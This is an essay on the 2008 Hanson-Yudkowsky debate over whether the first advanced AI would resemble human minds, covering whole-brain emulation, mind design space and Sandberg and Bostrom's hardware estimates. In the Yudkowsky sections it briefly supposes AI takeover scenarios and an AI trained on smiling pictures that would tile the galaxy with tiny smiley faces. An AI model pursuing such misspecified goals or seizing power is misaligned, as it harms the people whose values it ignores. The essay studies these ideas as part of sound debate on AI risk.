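# Whole-brain emulation and the case that the first advanced AI would be close to human minds

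## The 2008 dispute and what it means for a mind to be near ours

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of making a machine mind by copying a human one. Engineers would scan a person's brain, build a computer model of its cells and their connections, and run the model, which should then behave as that person would. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If someone did it before anyone learned how to build a comparable mind from scratch, the first advanced AI (roughly, the first machine that can do most of the mental work people do) would start out very much like a person.

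Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, disagreed in 2008 about whether the first advanced AI would be close to human minds. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who, according to his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he had already analysed how AI and human psychology were likely to differ.

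### The order of events

Yudkowsky set out his picture of possible minds in a post of 25 June 2008, according to MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. His exchange with Hanson came that autumn. Most of what survives of it is in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), MIRI's collection of the posts and some of the comments. The book opens with Hanson's post of 12 November 2008 about an imaginary company whose tools improve one another until it can take over the world, and the main run of posts ends on 15 December. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject again in person on 29 June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. By then Yudkowsky had left Overcoming Bias for a new site, Less Wrong. Hanson returned to the subject again in a 2014 post, according to LessWrong's page on the debate.

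"Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in capability through self-improvement. The debate was mostly about how fast machine intelligence would grow and whether one project could pull far ahead of everybody else. The motion at Jane Street was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming or industry did. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. You could take either side without taking a position on how human-like the machines would be.

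The question of whether early AI would resemble human minds came up indirectly in the 2008 dispute. On 22 November Hanson worked through the AI scenario he said he understood best, whole-brain emulation. On 8 December Yudkowsky, trying to find the source of the disagreement, complained that Hanson's models were full of "opaque agents", black boxes that were like people but more numerous and cheaper. He described the challenge of his own profession as breaking loose from "the tiny human dot in mind-design space". Hanson answered the next day with a sketch of history in which people may move onto computer hardware as emulations within a century, and "later we could make AIs by transferring mind content to new mind architectures."

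Hanson's post of 22 November took emulations as given, and he told commenters that the likelihood of this scenario compared with others was a matter for other posts. Elsewhere in the exchange, he called brain emulation the largest technological disruption he could foresee as more likely than not to occur. Together with the sketch of 9 December, this implies that the first advanced machine minds would probably be close to human ones. But that conclusion is mostly an inference from his remarks, and the thesis he was defending was about growth.

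### Yudkowsky's map

Mind design space is "the configuration space of possible minds" (LessWrong, *Mind design space*), an imaginary space in which every possible mind has a location and similar designs sit close together. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces the idea to an essay that Aaron Sloman published in 1984, before the debate began.

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky draws possible minds as nested regions within a sphere. All humans fit into one tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much from each other. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than we are but which we would still recognise as people. A wider volume around the ellipse holds the posthuman minds, meaning everything that a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere contains minds-in-general, including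 possible AIs so odd that they aren't even posthuman.

The sphere of minds lies within a larger space of optimization processes. An optimization process is, loosely, anything that searches among possibilities and pushes the world towards some of them. Natural selection is one, since it produces complex designs, but it is not a mind. Yudkowsky put its earliest form, sexless replication in a tidal pool, at the very bottom, below humans. He thought that AIXI, the researcher Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, arguably also belongs outside the sphere.

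He wanted the map mainly to stop people from asking what "AIs" will do, as if AIs formed a natural class. Humans form one because they share a brain architecture, but "AI", on his account, is more like a word for everything that isn't a duck. His supporting argument considered only the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are around two to the trillionth power of possible specifications, so a claim that all minds do X has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does X has that many chances to be true. One should therefore be slow to say either that all minds do something or that none do.

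This seems right as a warning against sweeping generalisations, but it is little help in predicting which minds people will build, because engineers don't pick specifications at random. Similarly, nearly all possible computer programs of a given length do nothing useful, and the ones people write fall in a few small regions of the space.

The distance between two minds also depends on what is measured, as Phil Goetz, one of the post's first readers, pointed out in a comment. Yudkowsky had remarked that one AI design might have less in common with another than you have with a petunia. His reason was that you and the petunia share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that evolution has left nearly untouched for two billion years because so much else came to depend on it. Goetz replied that ATP synthase is a building block, and that very different things can be made from the same blocks. Every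 English document contains the word "the", but it would be absurd to conclude that *Hamlet* has more in common with an English restaurant menu than with a play in another language. Goetz accepted that the space of possible minds is very large, but objected to how Yudkowsky measured distance within it. A person is close to a petunia in shared molecular parts, but far from it in anything to do with thinking. Another commenter asked where cats would go in the drawing, given how many brain structures they share with us, but the drawing has no scale by which to place them.

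### Emulations, de novo AI and human-derived AI

Three terms help to say where on the map a given machine might fall.

An *em* is the mind that runs as a whole-brain emulation. If engineers scanned a tax lawyer's brain and ran the result on a server, the em would remember her clients and give the advice she would have given. Hanson called such minds "bots" in the post of 22 November, then suggested "ems" in the comments. Yudkowsky accepted the term but asked what had been wrong with "uploads". Hanson later told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that an em replaces the signal-processing function of a brain, and that building one requires knowing how each type of cell processes signals but not why the whole arrangement works.

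A *de novo AI* is a machine mind that its makers design or train without copying any particular brain. An example would be a system whose engineers write its learning rules and then let it learn by trial and error in a simulated world. The phrase is Yudkowsky's, from the same comment thread. He sharply distinguished such AIs from ems, which he said were "not part of the AI family" but belonged to "the modified-human family". On his map, that puts ems in the dot or just outside it.

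*Human-derived AI* is the broadest of the three terms. It covers any machine mind that takes much of its structure or knowledge from people, by any route. The em of the tax lawyer is an extreme case. A language model that learns from an enormous body of human writing is another example, and it is also de novo, since nobody scanned a brain to make it. The terms overlap because whether anyone copied a brain is a separate question from how much of the finished mind came from people. Hanson's view relied on this broader idea as well as on emulation. At Jane Street he argued that machines were far behind us and would somehow have to get "what's in our head" transferred to them, but he didn't insist on scanning as the method.

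### Four senses of "near"

Since the map has no scale, "close to human" can mean several things, and a mind that qualifies in one sense may fail badly in another. At least four senses matter here:

- Shared origin: how much of the mind came from human beings, whether by copying, inheritance or teaching.
- Similar internal design: whether the mind has the same sorts of parts in the same sort of arrangement.
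- Similar behaviour: whether it does what a person would do in the same circumstances, at something like the same pace.
- Similar values: whether it wants, for their own sake, the things that people want.

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues argue in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that people often confuse human intelligence with human psychology more broadly. A machine could match us at solving problems without having anything like our moods or attachments.

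In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) illustrates nearness in design by comparing Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, with Benny Hill, the television comedian. Their personalities seem very different, but he argues that this is only because our sense of scale comes from dealing with other humans. If you saw their brains side by side, you might be unable to tell whose was whose. Bostrom adds in a footnote that differences which look small can greatly affect how a brain works. Similar design therefore doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

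A mind's values can vary independently of its other traits. The main thesis of Bostrom's paper is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky's own hopes depended on something similar. The "Friendly AI" he wanted to build would have had a thoroughly inhuman design, but its values would have been near ours because its goals would have come from what the human species as a whole would want on reflection. ELIZA, an early chatbot, was near us in neither design nor values, yet its conversation was enough like a person's that naive users credited it with a mind.

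Hanson's later writing relies on shared origin. In Quillette he calls AIs "literally our descendants", on the grounds that we are giving them tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship and law, and that they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help to build. This is partly a claim about values. But he also expects these descendants to spread out through mind-space and create "even more spectacular kinds of minds", and he tells readers that natural selection favours caring about one's descendants even when they differ greatly from oneself. He therefore means the kinship to hold even after AIs have stopped resembling us, which is a different and weaker assurance than a promise that future minds will want what we want.

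### An em at a thousand times human speed

An em of the tax lawyer that ran a thousand times faster than her brain did would be far from her in speed, even though ems seem near us in every sense. Shulman used the thousandfold figure in the debate when he suggested that a secretive project could prove its success to a backer by having such an em produce complex original text immediately after a request.

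The emulated lawyer is as close to a human being in origin as a machine can get, because she is a copy of one. If the scan was good, she is also close in design, with the same circuits running on different hardware at a faster clock speed. She answers questions as the original lawyer would have.

From outside, though, she behaves unlike any human who has ever lived. Running a thousand times faster than a human brain, she does 8,000 hours of thinking in an eight-hour working day, or about eleven months without a break. If you pause for one second, she waits nearly seventeen minutes for your next word. After a calendar year she has a thousand years of experience, more than any human brain has ever had to hold. The speedup may be much larger. Yudkowsky pointed out that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and he thought it physically possible to run a brain a million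 times faster. At that rate a subjective year takes about half a minute.

It is harder to say how close her values would be to ours. Hanson told Horgan that ems would have "mostly the same range of desires as humans", because they inherit them from the brain that evolution produced. Bostrom agrees that an emulation might inherit its template's motives, but he warns that the copying, or later enhancement, could easily corrupt them. When someone first switches her on, the safest guess is that the em wants what the lawyer wanted, but that guess is much less safe a thousand years later.

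Yudkowsky's own remarks on ems are consistent because they are about different things. In his comment of 22 November, he was considering what an em is like inside, and was unimpressed: ems were "just people in silicon instead of carbon". On 8 December, he was considering what ems could do to the world, and listed thinking speeds thousands or millions of times faster than ours among the changes that ought to make the future unrecognisable.

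### Which part of the space

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that the space of possible minds is huge. In Quillette, he describes humans as "just one kind of mind, out of a vast space of possible minds". But he didn't accept the size of that space as grounds for a forecast. On 10 December 2008, after reading Yudkowsky on the brain's defects and the extremes of the universe, he compared himself to the woman in the Monty Python sketch who hears how vast the cosmos is and agrees to give up her liver. He replied that even granting that evolution is a stupid designer and left plenty of room for improvement, we still don't know how easily anyone will find the improvements.

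So the dispute that matters is about which part of mind design space the first advanced AI would come from, and in which of the four senses it would be near us. Yudkowsky thought that researchers with deep enough insight would build a mind from first principles, and he saw no particular reason for it to be close to human minds. Hanson expected otherwise for two reasons. Engineers might copy a brain before anyone understood intelligence well enough to design it, and the knowledge and habits a mind inherits might matter more than the cleverness of its basic architecture. Either could be true without the other. Even if both are true, they concern only where machine minds begin, and later minds could still differ greatly from the first.

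## Yudkowsky's case that AI would be designed from insight and far from human

Yudkowsky expected the first machine minds to be unlike human ones. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture. AIs needn't share it, so no fact about people carries over to them by default. An AI would get bored or bear grudges only if something in the way it was built made it do so.

Yudkowsky thought people went wrong here mainly by putting themselves in the machine's place. They ask what they would do if they were an AI, and assume the machine would do the same. Or they think of behaviour that would be senseless for them and conclude that no mind could behave that way, as if a sensible little person inside the machine would read through the program and refuse to run it. The machine has no such person inside it and does whatever its parts make it do, so a forecast has to start from the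 parts.

To get from "needn't be near" to "would be far", Yudkowsky also needed a view about how people would go about building an AI.

### Lift and the bird

Yudkowsky gave that view in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a post of 7 December 2008 included in his collection with Hanson. It opens with a conversation he had with a man outside the field, though he says AI professionals had told him much the same things. The man admires neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain's cells, because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answers that it is bad not to know how your AI works. The man then proposes scanning a brain and duplicating it neuron by neuron, since humans are the only systems we know to be intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that it's hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow manage it. You need the concept of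 aerodynamic lift, and then you can see how something could fly without being just like a bird.

This advice about how to succeed also implies that the resulting AI would be less like a human mind. The better engineers understand lift, the less they have to copy from birds, which is why airliners have wings but no feathers. Similarly, engineers with a theory of intelligence would take from the brain only what the theory required. That might include a way of learning causes from evidence, but there is no obvious reason it would include jealousy.

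In the same post he listed five popular plans for getting AI without the theory: run the best neural networks on a supercomputer that matches the brain's operations per second, wait for the Internet to become complex enough to be intelligent, type in an enormous number of common-sense facts, duplicate a brain from scans, or rerun natural selection on a computer. He thought all five were ways of persuading yourself that you can build a mind without knowing how minds work. But he conceded that the last two would eventually work if people kept at them long enough with enough resources. He warned that simulated evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon, but gave no such warning about brain duplication.

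Yudkowsky objected to copying for two reasons, neither of which was that it couldn't be done. The first was that the habit of looking for ways around understanding intelligence makes people mistake their own ignorance for a fact about intelligence. Stars, chemistry and life all looked impenetrable once, and the work got much easier after scientists understood them. The second was about safety. If you don't know how your AI works, you can't predict that it will do anything good. That worry is serious for a neural network trained from scratch but weaker for a faithful copy of a person, because we can predict a good deal about people we know well without understanding their brains.

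The bird analogy has a similar limit. In *Failure By Analogy* (18 November 2008), Yudkowsky argued that we shouldn't expect neural networks to think just because they are massively parallel and distributed, as brains are, since sharing a few features with something that works doesn't reproduce its results. *Failure By Affective Analogy* is harsher, and compares flapping-wing machines with the alchemists' attempts to make gold by mixing lead with things that seemed similar to gold, though he allowed that flapping was "worth trying once". One reader of the earlier post replied that flapping is a sensible first guess, because birds flap and fly, as long as you don't assume it will work. The makers of an em, however, would copy everything that matters to how the brain works, including whatever they didn't understand, so an em isn't an analogy of this kind. A complete enough copy of a bird would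 fly even if nobody understood lift.

Yudkowsky also set a high standard for what counted as understanding. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) begins by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He argued that the difficulty of the subject doesn't explain the field's bad reputation, since making a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, yet stellar astronomers aren't known for promising to make stars and failing.

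Yudkowsky hoped, more than he predicted, that researchers would reach the necessary insight first. *What I Think, If Not Why*, his list of positions from 11 December, describes the default as an AI built by researchers with shallow insights. It improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift until it becomes clever enough to guarantee its own further changes. Its values then freeze for good. He wanted deep insight because he saw no other way to aim precisely enough at good values.

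Yudkowsky's case is stronger than the label "visionary engineering" suggests, because it doesn't depend on the engineers being brilliant. Engineers who understand intelligence well copy only what they need from people, while those who understand it badly get a mind whose values nobody chose.

### What the design would leave out

Yudkowsky expected AI to be designed very differently from the human brain partly because he had a low opinion of the brain's design. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, he calls the brain an "incremental layer of icing on a chimpanzee cake". Its signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse gives off around a million times the heat that physics requires for a one-bit operation at room temperature. He saw no reason to think the brain's software was any closer to its limits than the hardware was.

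He also argued that humans are roughly the least intelligent creatures that could have started a technological civilisation. If a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough, civilisation would have started at that lower level of intelligence. An engineer designing an AI has no reason to aim for the human level.

Yudkowsky also uses a parable about the first replicator, the molecule that started evolution. That molecule had to be something that could form by accident. Later replicators were produced by earlier ones, so they could take forms that would never have arisen by accident. Human minds are like the first replicator in that no other mind designed them, and the minds we design could have forms that evolution would never have reached. This is a good reason to think that designs far from human are possible, though the first products of a new process are often close to what came before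 it.

The clearest account of what the builders would put in at the start is in the comments on Hanson's post *Shared AI Wins*. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing human baby was an example of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson said that a baby has both, but that it also has a lot of genetic information about which patterns to expect and attend to, and parents who direct its attention and tell it things. Yudkowsky replied that he pictured an AI in much the same way, but with substantially less built in when it was first switched on.

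Most of what it did have would be priors, the expectations that a learner brings to the evidence. He wanted these in the system's way of working, and he didn't mean a list of statements it could recite. His main example was Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose a system starts with odds of 1:1 that a coin landed heads, then gets evidence that is four times as likely if the coin landed heads as if it landed tails. Its odds should become 4:1, or a probability of 80 percent. A system can do this without containing the formula, as long as its beliefs shift by the right amounts. Yudkowsky also named causal graphs, which represent what causes what, and modus ponens, the step from "if A then B" and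 "A" to "B".

Nothing on this list is unique to humans. Babies are born ready to take an interest in faces and voices because natural selection shaped them that way. In Yudkowsky's plan, programmers would do some of this shaping for the AI, and the AI would do more of it as it developed. Unless somebody added an interest in faces, the AI would have to discover from the data that faces were worth looking at, and it might do so for reasons quite unlike a baby's.

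In *Two Visions Of Heritage*, Hanson described Yudkowsky's AI as reinventing everything from scratch with only its architecture and raw data. Yudkowsky said that this summary didn't represent his views "even poorly". A small group of programmers would teach his AI, and it would later have a huge supply of electronic data to learn from. But he thought that intelligence lay in the ability to learn, that this ability was mostly architecture, and that architecture was mostly a matter of deep insights. On that view, human writing can teach an AI about us without making it like us. Hanson thought that intelligence depended far more on inherited material, and much of their dispute is about this difference.

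### Two AIs and an apple

Yudkowsky's best-known example of concepts that a system forms for itself is in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. Two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it. He argued that even if both run the same source code, their thoughts are then effectively in different languages, and neither can simply copy the other's new knowledge. Because both saw the apple at the same moment, they could use it to identify a concept they have in common and work towards a shared language from there. This would be harder still for two AIs with different architectures.

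Yudkowsky was arguing here that one AI is more likely to grow far ahead of the others if AIs can't easily share what they learn. He wrote that the barriers to sharing improvements were large between AIs of diverse design, incredibly huge between AIs and uploaded humans, and close to absolute between AIs and biological humans. Uploads would have this problem because they would still run on the brain's design, which he called a "huge mass of spaghetti code" that nobody had documented or designed for upgrading.

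The apple example is weaker evidence than it seems that AI would be far from human. Its two AIs have identical designs and still can't read each other's thoughts, so unreadable thoughts aren't a reliable sign of a distant design. Two people who see the same apple presumably also store it in different patterns of connections, but they can communicate in words, so one can say "apple" and the other can hand it over.

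The example does support a narrower worry, that an AI which works out its own concepts may not form the ones its makers had in mind. Yudkowsky mentions a book that proposed teaching an AI to value happiness by rewarding it on pictures of smiling people. He expected such an AI to turn the galaxy into tiny molecular smiley faces. The pictures would be full of human content, and the AI might well classify every one of them as a person would, but its goal would still be one that no person has. Of the four senses of "near", it could be near us in behaviour throughout its training and far from us in values.

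### Ems as modified humans

None of this applies to ems, and Yudkowsky didn't think it did. He put them outside "the AI family" in his comment on Hanson's scenario of 22 November 2008, and expected them to have the usual advantages and disadvantages of modified humans. He thought they would resent exploitation and that their brains would be very hard to modify without superhuman intelligence. He also imagined lots of smart people who had seemed nice at first all slowly going insane in the same way.

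Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could improve ems much without understanding how they worked. Hanson had supposed that em-makers would take shortcuts in the simulation, check that the em stayed sane, and quickly make it several orders of magnitude more efficient. Yudkowsky answered that making an emulated bird that much more efficient without understanding how it flew was a much stronger claim than proposing to emulate the bird. He suspected that anyone who could do this with a brain would know enough to write an AI from scratch, and that a technology able to make uploads a thousand times more efficient without driving them mad could also upgrade them.

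Yudkowsky may have been too quick here, because trial and error can make some progress without a theory. An engineer can leave out some chemical detail, run the em for a day, and put the detail back if the em stops making sense. No one knows how far that would get. Hanson himself expected the easy savings to run out soon.

If ems count as modified humans, Yudkowsky can agree that they would be near us in every sense and still hold that AI would not be. Suppose ems arrive first. Hanson could then say that the first advanced AI was close to human, and Yudkowsky could say that no AI had arrived yet, only humans running on faster hardware. They would be describing the same event and disagreeing only about what to call it. The remaining questions are whether ems or de novo AIs will come first, and what de novo AIs will be like. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky noted that Hanson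 seemed to expect uploads first, and set the matter aside as "a whole 'nother story".

With this move, his argument no longer covers the first machine minds in general. Anyone asking which machine minds will first do most people's mental work has to include ems, whatever family they belong to.

The two families also seem unlikely to stay separate. Hanson suggested in *Wrapping Up* that developers in a world with ems could model AI architectures on ems, and so match the AIs' values to ours more reliably. But Carl Shulman, commenting on Hanson's scenario, asked whether a million copies of an em, thinking a thousand times faster than we do and free to experiment on working emulations, couldn't write a superhuman AI by hand within a month. If they could, a world of near-human machine minds might not last long.

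### Hanson's answer

In a post on 8 December, Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. Soon afterwards in the same post he discussed the brain's flaws and the extremes of the universe, and Hanson took these remarks as his answer. In *What Core Argument?*, Hanson doubted that improvements would be easy to find. He also objected that one could not tell from the brain's flaws or the size of the space how much architecture contributes to a mind compared with content. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean the many small pieces, such as facts and habits.

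Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Hanson had misread him, and that the question about insights had nothing to do with the passage Hanson quoted. He then defended the argument from flaws on its merits. Human intelligence has no privileged position, he said, and its flaws are obvious, so correcting them would be enough to surpass it. He estimated that scientists spend so little time thinking about key insights, compared with the time they lose to red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom, that a speedup of at least a thousandfold was possible. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

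Hanson has the stronger argument here. A visible flaw in the human mind is evidence that a better mind could exist, but very little evidence about how hard it would be to find one. Nor does it make a mind far from human more likely than one nearby. An em cured of distraction and wishful thinking would be a sharper person whose mind was still close to human. Yudkowsky's thousandfold figure was also only his impression and wasn't based on any measurement.

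The flight analogy holds only if intelligence, like lift, has a compact theory to find. Hanson doubted that it does. In a comment on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he said that some systems are just a mass of details, and that you master them by mastering the details. He later compared minds to cities, which work well mostly because people get a lot of small things right, and nobody expects a deep theory of cities to suddenly produce a rival to New York. In *Wrapping Up*, he calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰), which he thought was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He asked what evidence there was that so many discoveries would come so close together, and said that in AI research he had mostly seen permutations of a few recycled ideas.

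Yudkowsky reasonably separated the question of whether compact insights exist from how soon anyone would find them, but his evidence on both was thin. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he offered Bayes nets, diagrams that show which facts bear on which others, as his example of a deep insight. He also asked readers to notice how much more lawful intelligence seemed since they started reading his posts, and to extrapolate. He admitted that he had not yet argued the point much.

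But Hanson's objections mainly concern how fast AI would improve, and a mind that improves slowly can still be far from ours. If a team spent eighty years working out a design from general principles, one tedious detail after another, the result could still have very little of the human brain in it. To show that early AI would be close to human minds, Hanson needed to go beyond doubts about insight and explain why builders would have to take a great deal from people, whether by copying whole brains or by passing on what those brains contain.

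## Hanson's first argument: copying a brain may come before understanding intelligence

Hanson's first reason for expecting human-like machines was that engineers might learn to copy a brain before anyone learned how brains think. He had made this argument fourteen years before the debate, in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). He suggested that designing an intelligent system from scratch may be one of the hardest problems people will ever take on. Computers get cheaper whether or not anyone solves it, so we might have machines with the brain's raw computing power and not know how to program them to think.

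He called this his impression from nine years of AI research, and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. In a footnote he guessed that the computers of 1994 might already be good enough to run a slow AI that interacted little with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer. If so, AI still lacked the necessary software, and faster machines wouldn't provide it.

Hanson proposed to get around the problem by copying the software in a person's brain. Programmers who want an old program on a new computer can study what it does and write a new version, which is roughly how Hanson saw AI research. They can also port it by moving the existing code across, which requires knowing the language of the code but not how the program works. In a later talk, *The Age of Em*, Hanson used the example of an emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one so that it can run the old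 software. In a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of cells and synapses (the junctions where cells pass signals to one another). If engineers can model those, the copy will have the person's memories and skills.

If people copy brains because they don't yet understand them, the copies would stay close to the human originals, since people can't redesign a brain they don't understand. Hanson thought the era of uploads would end when people learned enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially, or when human-level AI became affordable.

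Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, rejected the idea of porting a brain and saw no reason to think that anyone could ever make a functionally equivalent copy in software. Computers do differ from brains in that engineers design them so that the logic doesn't depend on the exact currents in the chip, and publish the rules the logic follows. Nobody designed the brain with such a separation or wrote a specification for it.

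### What the engineers would need

Hanson's plan needs three technologies: a way to scan a particular brain, a model of how each type of cell behaves, and a computer that can run all the models together. The fullest treatment from the time is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It grew out of a workshop in May 2007 that Hanson attended. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reported its release in *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* on 29 October 2008, less than four weeks before Hanson's post on emulations.

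Scanning a brain with anything like the technology of 2008 would destroy it. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into blocks, slice the blocks and photograph every slice. Software would then trace each cell from one slice to the next. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a cell, can be 50 nanometres across or less, so most of the workshop's participants thought the images would have to resolve details of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes are sharp enough but show little of the chemistry, so researchers would have to infer how a synapse acts from how it looks. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the extent to which this is possible as an open question.

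A scan records a brain at a single moment. To simulate the brain in action, engineers need a rule for each kind of part that determines its next state and outgoing signals from its current state and incoming signals. Hanson argued in 1994 that good enough rules must exist, because ordinary physics is local and a brain's state survives small disturbances, but he allowed that the rules might be hard to find. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity matter in the brain, which Hanson thought extremely unlikely.

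A map of a nervous system does not show how its cells behave electrically. Biologists published a complete map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but Sandberg and Bostrom noted that, 22 years later, researchers still lacked detailed measurements of the cells' electrical behaviour, probably because the cells are so small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a more recent essay, treats scanning and modelling as two largely separate problems, and notes that even a perfect scan is useless without a model to run it.

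The computer has to hold all this, update it fast enough, and give the em some kind of body and surroundings. Hanson thought an em with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, but that crude eyes and fingers might be enough for one that wrote novels or did mathematics. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, much less than emulating the brain itself would take.

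A blogger at Econlib (2008) thought the body was a more basic obstacle. He argued that a brain depends on the body's experiences, so an emulator plugged into his head couldn't catch a baseball without having lived in his body while he learned. He had put this to Hanson, who was unconvinced. The objection would be a good one if engineers were building a generic brain, but a scan of someone who can already catch should include whatever the learning left behind. The em would still have trouble with a body unlike the one it learned in, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected new emulations to need time and effort to get used to their bodies.

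None of these steps requires a theory of intelligence. The engineers need a database of parts and the local rules for how those parts change. Suppose the brain binds separate features into one concept by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. If the cell models are right, the rhythm will appear in the em even if the engineers don't know about it.

Sandberg and Bostrom qualified this claim more than Hanson did. They thought brain emulation required some understanding of function, because researchers must decide which data matter and recognise when a model has gone wrong. But they thought it required far less than a full understanding of how the brain produces thought. Their estimate seems to me too low only if the important details turn out to be ones nobody thought to record.

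### Emulation in symbols

Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a strict definition of what the copy must do. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the brain at time *t*, *I* its input and *O* its output. Then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

where *f* is the rule that turns one state into the next and *g* is the rule that turns a state into behaviour. A simulation has to start from a similar state and give nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. An emulation must also use the same rule *f*, apart from any relabelling of the states, so that it goes through the same internal steps. A program that had merely learned to imitate the tax lawyer's answers would be a simulation of her at best. An em of her would be near her in design as well as behaviour.

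Nobody could meet this standard if it were taken strictly. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original behave quite differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The em might then choose tea on a morning when the lawyer would have chosen coffee, but it would only do things that she might have done.

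### How much detail, and how big a computer

The plan works only if engineers can ignore most of what goes on in a brain. A laser can be modeled without following every atom, because the light settles into patterns that have their own simpler rules. Sandberg and Bostrom call this *scale separation*, meaning that events below a certain scale affect larger-scale events only through a few summary quantities. They didn't know whether the brain has a usable cut-off of this kind. Stimulating a single neuron can affect an animal's decision about what it senses, so small events sometimes matter. They wrote that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off at all.

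They listed eleven possible levels of detail and estimated what most of them would require for a human brain running at normal speed. The table gives seven of these estimates, all from 2008. The years are the earliest in which a million dollars would buy the required processing power, first if prices followed the supercomputer trend and then if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers.

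| What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| The above, plus electrical state within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
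| The above, plus protein levels and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| The above, plus states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| Movements of single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The estimate of 10²² operations a second comes from dividing the brain's cells into about 10¹⁵ compartments, each of which needs roughly a thousand operations per update and ten thousand updates a second. The fastest supercomputer of June 2008 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which was too slow by a factor of about ten million.

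In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put the necessary level of detail somewhere between the firing of each neuron and the concentrations of small molecules. Two hoped that a coarser model would do. Two others thought that the first emulations might have to model protein complexes, even if later ones didn't. The computing power needed varies by another factor of ten million across the range most participants chose, which amounts to 25 years of progress on the faster trend and 45 on the slower.

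For a project with a billion dollars instead of a million, Sandberg and Bostrom moved the supercomputer dates about 11 years earlier and the others about 19. The hardware for a model of the cells' electrical states would then be available in 2022 or 2049, which fits their rough conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if that level of detail is enough. But these dates are for hardware only, and a team would also need cell models to run on it.

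Hanson disagreed with Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap about which part of emulation would take longest. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008), he expected good enough hardware and scans within a few decades, and thought the cell models might well take longer. He pointed out that researchers already had adequate models of some parts after only modest effort, and saw no reason why the rest should be harder. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for huge scanning facilities were most likely to limit a successful programme.

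If cell models come last, computers powerful enough to run an em will exist for years before the first em does, and researchers building de novo AI can use them too. De novo AI may also need much less computing power than an em, since it doesn't have to reproduce the chemistry of a synapse to get its effect. Hanson's argument therefore requires the software problem to stay unsolved through a long period of cheap and plentiful hardware. He believed that it would, but cheap hardware also lets people try many more ideas.

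### The exchange of November 2007

A year before the debate, Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list against the idea that emulation would come first. Hanson had written that he used his rough estimate of when emulation would arrive as an anchor for thinking about when AI would. On 10 November 2007, Yudkowsky replied by asking for a single case in the history of technology in which someone *first* reproduced a useful effect by emulating biology at a low level, without understanding how that level produced the effect. He wrote that one example wouldn't surprise him, but that three examples, or a single major one, would.

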